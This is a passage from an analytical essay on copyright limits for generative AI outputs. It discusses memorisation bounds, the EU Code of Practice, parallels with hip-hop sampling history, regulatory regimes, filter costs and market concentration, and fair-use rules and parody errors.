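The main legal objection is that infringement does not depend on probability. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that such limits are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A model is much more likely to write a parody of a song if it has seen the song, so a strict limit would suppress parodies that fair use allows. The limit could also miss infringement, because a "safe" model that never saw the song might have learned its words from an unlicensed copy in someone's novel. A court would not excuse the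 copying just because the words came second-hand.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy the condition and still reproduce its training data word for word, because the limit applies to one prompt at a time. Each answer may reveal up to k bits of information, so a user who sends enough prompts can piece the data together. Cohen built special models for the proof and accepts that the condition may still be useful in practice.

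Cohen would instead protect the careful user. If a person would be very unlikely to copy a work while using a model trained without it, his standard guarantees that the risk is also low with the real model. He shows that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single item, can provide this guarantee if no protected work appears, even in adapted form, in more than one item. The limit on that risk rises with the number of protected works, so he calls the result mostly theoretical.

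*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit copying by existing language models. It pairs a powerful model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step it blends the two models' predictions, and a set budget limits how far the result can move from the small model's prediction. The budget shrinks if the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book, and any unused part carries over to later steps. In tests on 16 in-copyright novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the powerful model and the small one. With Llama 3.1 70B, generation took only about 1.1 times as much computation. In the method's main form, the budget limits an average over possible answers, so a single answer can still exceed it.

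### A European duty without a number

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adopts none of these limits. Companies can follow it to show that they meet the copyright duties in the EU's AI Act. Those that sign promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users in the documentation if the model is open source. The promise applies whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another business. What counts as proportionate depends partly on the company's size, so a start-up can do less than a large provider.

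Earlier drafts were more specific about the model itself. According to the law firms Taylor Wessing (2025) and Slaughter and May, respectively, the second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too exactly, and the third called for reasonable efforts to prevent memorisation that "repeatedly" led to infringing outputs. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version dropped the measure on memorisation and kept only the duty concerning outputs.

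In Kaplow's terms, the duty is a standard, and it can fit cases that a numerical threshold would get wrong. A company could let a model quote a few bars in a pastiche and still block it from reproducing a short poem. But following the Code does not prove that a company has complied with copyright law, so it does not give the certainty of a safe harbour.

Each company that relies on text matching still has to choose a threshold for its filter, and the Code does not require the company to publish it. GitHub's threshold of 150 characters and Germany's of 160 are public, so people can debate them. The Code also gives copyright owners a way to complain when a company breaks its promises, but it gives none to users whose lawful requests the filter refused.

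## What the sampling record predicts for AI outputs

Writers on AI and copyright often treat the sampling cases as a precedent. *Dream machine* (2026), an account of AI and the creative economy, calls *Grand Upright* and *Bridgeport* "the cleanest available templates" for disputes over AI training, and Daily Journal's *The AI copyright war* (2025) compares the sampling era with the AI era and recommends licensing. Sampling is more comparable to AI outputs than to AI training, because a listener can compare a generated song with an older one. Even so, the history of hip-hop is a guide to AI only where the same causes apply.

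### The findings and their probable causes

| Finding | Probable cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Producers kept sampling but used fewer samples per song, and small samples almost vanished | Each sample needed its own permissions, however short it was | Strong for the pattern, moderate for the cause |
| Labels cleared samples that the law may have let them use freely | One claim could stop a whole album | Fairly strong, mostly from people in the trade |
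| Producers replayed old songs more often | A replay needed no licence for the recording | Moderate, since G-funk also made replays fashionable |
| Clearance weighed most on independent musicians | Agents charged the same whatever a song sold | Moderate, and no study found that the major labels gained market share |
| Sampled songs usually gained a few listeners | A sample advertises its source and rarely replaces it | Fairly strong for hits |

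The finding about listeners does not apply to a chatbot that prints a whole lyric, because the reader then does not need the original. The other findings depend on conditions in the music business that may not hold for AI companies.

### Five conditions compared

A person chose every sample that McLeish counted, and a label's staff could listen to each track before release. Nobody can listen to everything a music generator produces. If each of Suno's two million paying subscribers made ten songs a week, the company would produce about a billion songs a year. If one in a million led to a lawsuit, there would be about 1,000 suits a year, compared with about 16 in Haley's count of disputes over compositions. At the $521,000 trial cost that Haley cites, those suits would cost $521 million. One ruling can settle many similar claims, and most owners would never sue, but courts cannot police outputs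 one at a time.

Kaplow's analysis supports using rules for acts that are frequent and similar. Requests for the lyrics of a named song fit this description, while requests for a parody or a tribute are frequent but varied.

Identifying the source is also harder with AI. A sampler knows which record he copied, but a chatbot's user may not, as the Buddy Holly request to Claude showed. A provider can trace a word-for-word output by searching an index of protected works, if the index includes the source. Predicting what a model might repeat takes far more effort. Lemley and Cooper cite researchers who used more than a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take more than 1,000 years on one GPU, and Books3 is only a small part of what Meta used to train its Llama models.

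A loosely similar output may have no single source. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Suppose songs differed only in tempo, and a model could generate any tempo between the slowest and fastest in its training data. If it trained on songs at 60, 90, 100 and 140 beats per minute, a track at 120 would infringe the song at 140, because the model could not go above 100 without it. If it also trained on a song at 138, the track would infringe neither fast song, because either one would have been enough.

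Liang and Lu prove that as a collection grows, the restricted share of outputs shrinks towards zero if new works rarely differ much from old ones. If some works are very unlike the rest, the restriction can last indefinitely. A law built on influence would therefore protect a pioneer more than a good band in a crowded genre. It would also be very hard to apply, since a provider would have to know what its model could produce if it were trained without each work in turn.

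AI also shifts the cost of compliance. Labels made musicians clear their own samples and carry the risk, but courts in Munich and Guangzhou put the liability for AI outputs on the provider, which has even more reason to be cautious than a label had. A subscriber who pays $10 for 100 songs brings in 10 cents a song. US statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work, so allowing an output loses money on average if it adds more than a one-in-1.5-million chance of the maximum award. At the $750 minimum, the threshold is one in 7,500.

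Providers have less reason to refuse requests than a simple calculation suggests, because US courts award statutory damages once per work, however many copies there are, and a generator that refuses too much loses customers. But the provider still takes most of the legal risk of a user's parody and gets very little of its value.

Imitating a style is an even cheaper substitute than interpolation was, because it needs no licence, while interpolation still needed one for the composition. A ban on recognisable outputs should therefore push users towards imitation faster than clearance pushed producers towards interpolation. Copyright owners may not like the result, because songwriters were at least paid for interpolations. Characters are harder to replace, since someone who wants Darth Vader will not be content with a similar character.

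Finally, one licence can cover far more uses than before. Klay's six agreements with the major labels cover far more music than the dozens of permissions that one dense collage could need. Catalogue deals remove most of the royalty stacking that made collage unaffordable, but owners may still want to refuse. A share of a royalty pool would not have satisfied Gilbert O'Sullivan, who did not want his song on a comic rap record. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that one work often has many rights holders, and that people can use a generator for purposes those holders would never endorse. According to Bloomberg Law, developers may prefer to license whole catalogues, while artists are likely to want consent that they can limit or withdraw.

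### A model provider is not a sampling artist

National Law Review's *AI Music Presents Novel Issues Within Current Frameworks* compares AI music with hip-hop but warns that AI sampling "differs fundamentally from human sampling". A sampling artist chooses a record for its sound or meaning and uses it in his own work, whereas a company that runs a generator doesn't choose particular records for a given song and has nothing to express in it. Public Enemy responded to legal pressure by changing their music, but a software company has no music to change. Counts of samples on rap records therefore cannot predict what such a company will do.

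The objection is right about artists, but an AI provider is more like a record label. A label stood between musicians and the public and set one policy for all its artists, much as a provider sets one policy for all its users.

The remaining differences mostly suggest that providers will be cruder than labels in deciding which uses to allow. De La Soul could argue with their label for a sample that mattered to them, but a provider has no reason to spend an hour deciding whether a 10-cent song is a parody.

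Users can avoid a provider's filter by running a downloadable model. Signed artists had no comparable option, but mashup DJs did because they worked outside the labels. If commercial generators block parodies, some users will probably turn to downloadable models. Copyright owners would earn nothing from the parodies made there, and researchers would struggle to count them.

### Predictions under four regimes

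A country could govern outputs in at least four ways:

- **Licence for every recognisable output.** The provider needs permission whenever people would recognise a protected work.
- **Safe harbour with filters.** The provider is safe if its filter blocks matches above a published limit.
- **Fair-use standard.** Courts weigh each disputed output afterwards.
- **Blanket licence.** One fee covers a whole catalogue for many outputs.

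The table predicts what would happen among commercial providers, with the level of confidence in brackets.

| Regime | Creative practice | Compliance cost | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every recognisable output | Fewer quotations and parodies, more imitation of style (fairly high) | Too high per use, so providers block instead of paying (high) | Rises among providers and owners (low) |
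| Safe harbour with filters | Short quotations survive, longer parodies often do not (moderate) | Mostly fixed (high) | Rises among providers unless they can share filters (moderate) |
| Fair-use standard | Widest range in law, narrower in practice (moderate) | Low until a dispute, then high (high) | Unclear (low) |
| Blanket licence | More remixing, but only of licensed songs and often inside one app (moderate) | Large fee to enter, little per use (moderate) | Rises if terms are secret or exclusive (moderate) |

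Producers dropped surface samples first under strict licensing, which suggests that quotations would disappear from AI outputs under a similar rule. A chatbot's passing allusion to a lyric is worth little to the provider but would need a licence just as a full copy would. A safe harbour would protect the allusion, but a provider would gain nothing by exceeding its limit, so its chatbot would often refuse to write a parody that needs the whole first verse.

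A fair-use standard allows more in law than a clearance rule, but the gain in practice is likely to be smaller, because labels could have relied on fair use throughout the 1990s and seldom did. A blanket licence encourages remixing, which is easy to track and pay for, but Udio's walled garden suggests that copyright owners will ask for limits on where the remixes can go.

Nobody will pay an agent $1,700 to clear a song that earns 10 cents, so a strict licensing requirement would lead most providers to block recognisable outputs and the richest to buy catalogue licences. Under a fair-use standard, the cost depends on whether anyone sues, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins. The cost of a blanket licence is the least certain because existing contracts are private.

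### Fixed costs and market share

Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year to build, update and run, however many outputs it checks. (The figure is invented.)

| Outputs a year | Filter cost per output |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 cent |
| 100 million | 10 cents |
| 1 million | $10 |

If a filter costs $10 million regardless of volume, a provider that earns 10 cents an output could absorb the cost at a billion outputs, where it comes to one cent each. At 100 million outputs the filter would use up all the provider's revenue, and at a million the provider could not operate. Clearance fees had the same effect on songs that sold few copies.

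Small providers are at less of a disadvantage if they can buy checks from a specialist. If the specialist charged two cents per check, a provider with a million outputs would pay $20,000. Copyright owners would have to give the specialist the same index of works they gave the large companies. The law could also require less of small providers, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

The sampling evidence is a reason for caution here, because Saúde looked for a gain in the major labels' market share and did not find one.

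Licences may raise barriers in another way. Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that large AI companies sometimes engage in "anticompetitive acquiescence", paying for training data they could have used for free because each deal adds to the evidence of a licensing market and so weakens later fair-use defences. Newcomers would then have to pay for everything from the start, although the large companies built their first models without paying. Lemley and Noti-Victor cite the earlier case of music streaming services, which paid an arguably duplicate royalty without objecting for almost a decade, until Congress made it compulsory. They concede that a company's motive is hard to establish, since it may just want to avoid an uncertain lawsuit. Lemley was representing Anthropic and Stability AI when the article appeared.

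Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent burdens a small company only if somebody sues it. Questioning engineers and hiring experts costs about the same whether the defendant is worth $100 billion or has four employees, but the small company would go bankrupt instead of paying. She notes that nearly all the defendants in the AI suits are well funded, as were the defendants Haley counted.

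Jing's argument is persuasive about lawsuits, but private companies also enforce copyright. An app store could ask a small AI company for the same promise about rights that music distributors ask of artists. Jing also makes an important exception for collective licensing. An organisation that licenses many works on standard terms could pursue small companies cheaply, much as some patent owners send out thousands of demand letters. A blanket licence could therefore reduce the cost of enforcing the law against start-ups as well as the cost of obeying it.

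Jing worries more about exclusive deals, which would lock rivals out even if training were fair use. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) adds that only the largest owners can negotiate directly with AI companies. ProMarket also describes OpenAI's reported agreement with the publisher News Corp, worth $250 million over five years, as a barrier to smaller developers. At $50 million a year, the agreement would cost five times as much as the invented filter while covering only one publisher.

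A compulsory licence, under which owners must accept a rate set by law, would prevent exclusivity. *Where Melodies Emerge from Algorithms* (Kurtz, 2024) proposes one for AI music, modelled on features already in US copyright law. The rate would be hard to set. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues that pricing one work among billions at the training stage may be impossible, though assigning a value may be easier once somebody uses an output commercially. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that too high a rate could keep newcomers out.

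### Turning fair use into rules

Scholars were proposing rules for fair use long before generative AI. Parchomovsky and Goldman (2007), in *Fair Use Harbors*, describe two academics who wanted to open a chapter on game theory with one line from a Rolling Stones song. The band's agent asked for $10,000. The academics thought they had a strong fair-use claim but left the line out anyway. Parchomovsky and Goldman would let anyone copy

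- 300 words or 15% of a text, whichever is less, if the text has at least 100 words
- ten seconds or 10% of a recording, whichever is less
- 30 seconds or 10% of a film, whichever is less, for use in another audiovisual work

Anyone who took more could still plead fair use. The authors wanted low limits without vague conditions, which they thought had weakened the Classroom Guidelines. Those guidelines, which educators, authors and publishers negotiated in the 1970s, let teachers copy a complete article of under 2,500 words but excluded a loosely defined group of "special works".

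Filters could apply such limits at almost no cost per output. But Parchomovsky and Goldman were thinking of a person making one new work, and a chatbot can answer the same person many times. The 15% limit would allow 45 words of a 300-word lyric, so a user who asked for a different 45 words each time would have the whole lyric after seven requests. To prevent this, a limit for AI would have to count what each user had already received or ban some kinds of request.

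Elkin-Koren and Fischman-Afori, in *Rulifying Fair Use* (2017), would rather have judges develop rules from cases. They discuss a suit by academic publishers against Georgia State University over excerpts that professors had put online for students. The trial judge reasoned that copying less than 10% of a book, or a single chapter, favoured fair use. The decision still took more than 300 pages to cover 99 claims, five of which succeeded. The appeals court rejected any fixed benchmark and sent 48 claims back. In another long decision, the trial court found that 41 of those were fair use.

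They argue that a rule of thumb would have guided other universities and left later judges free to depart from it. Judge Lee, who has 499 songs and several kinds of output before her in the case against Anthropic, could use a similar rule. *Fair Use, the Internet Age, and Rulifying the Blogosphere* (Goodyear, 2020) builds on their proposal and recommends rules for specific creative contexts.

*The Sub Rosa Rules of Copyright Fair Use* (Hughes, 2022) argues that courts already make fair-use rules without admitting it. Hughes finds such rules for parody and for searchable databases that do not replace the works copied. He considers outcomes fairly predictable only where a rule has formed. Most disputes over AI outputs still fall outside these rules, so their outcomes are unpredictable.

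According to Hughes, frequency and distrust of judges favour a rule, while rapid change favours a standard because detailed rules go out of date. The frequency of AI outputs therefore supports a rule, and the speed at which the technology changes supports a standard. Hughes gives an example of a rule that failed even though the technology was familiar. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was near must stop and get out of the car. In 1934 the Court heard a case in which box cars blocked a driver's view at a crossing with several tracks, and it went back to asking what a reasonable person would do.

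### Mistakes about parody, and who writes the limits

Software can match words but cannot easily tell why somebody used them. A filter would have caught 2 Live Crew's borrowing from "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the Supreme Court was willing to allow in a parody. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on the exceptions in EU copyright law. Models given extra training on particular texts often copied exact fragments of them into their answers. The evaluator scored those answers as more like quotation because new text surrounded the copied words. It did not check every condition of the quotation exception, such as whether the person quoting had lawful access or took a proportionate amount.

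A filter that inspects only the output cannot distinguish fair use from infringement when the difference depends on how the output is used. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) gives the example of a generated sample that might be fair use for a researcher who analyses it and an infringement for a company that sells it.

A filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of a billion outputs a year would stop a million lawful ones. Having people review each of these for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or the work of about 42 full-time employees. A large provider could afford to hire them, but it has little reason to unless the law requires it.

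The limits also depend on who negotiates them. Germany's limits for platforms seem to reflect bargaining more than evidence. Large copyright owners and large AI companies would probably negotiate any rule for AI outputs, and neither would represent parodists or start-ups. A provider that already has a good filter would benefit if the law required everyone to have one. Flexible doctrines have sometimes helped newcomers instead, though a newcomer has to survive the lawsuit first. According to Lawfare, US courts refused to let copyright owners block cable television and video recorders.

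These difficulties have led some scholars to reject a single answer. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that blanket fair use would weaken the incentive to create, that case-by-case fair use would deter cautious companies and creators, and that AI companies' market power would distort bargaining under strict rights. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) calls for rules specific to each use instead of a general exemption or a general compulsory licence. Menell proposed letting mashup artists choose between paying a rate set by law and arguing fair use.

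A law could follow the same approach for AI by setting a fixed rule for word-for-word copies above a short length and leaving everything else to a standard. Its weakness would be that cautious providers would set their filters to block much more than the rule required. Unless the law also limited blocking, as German law does for platforms, filters would often block parodies that the standard allowed.
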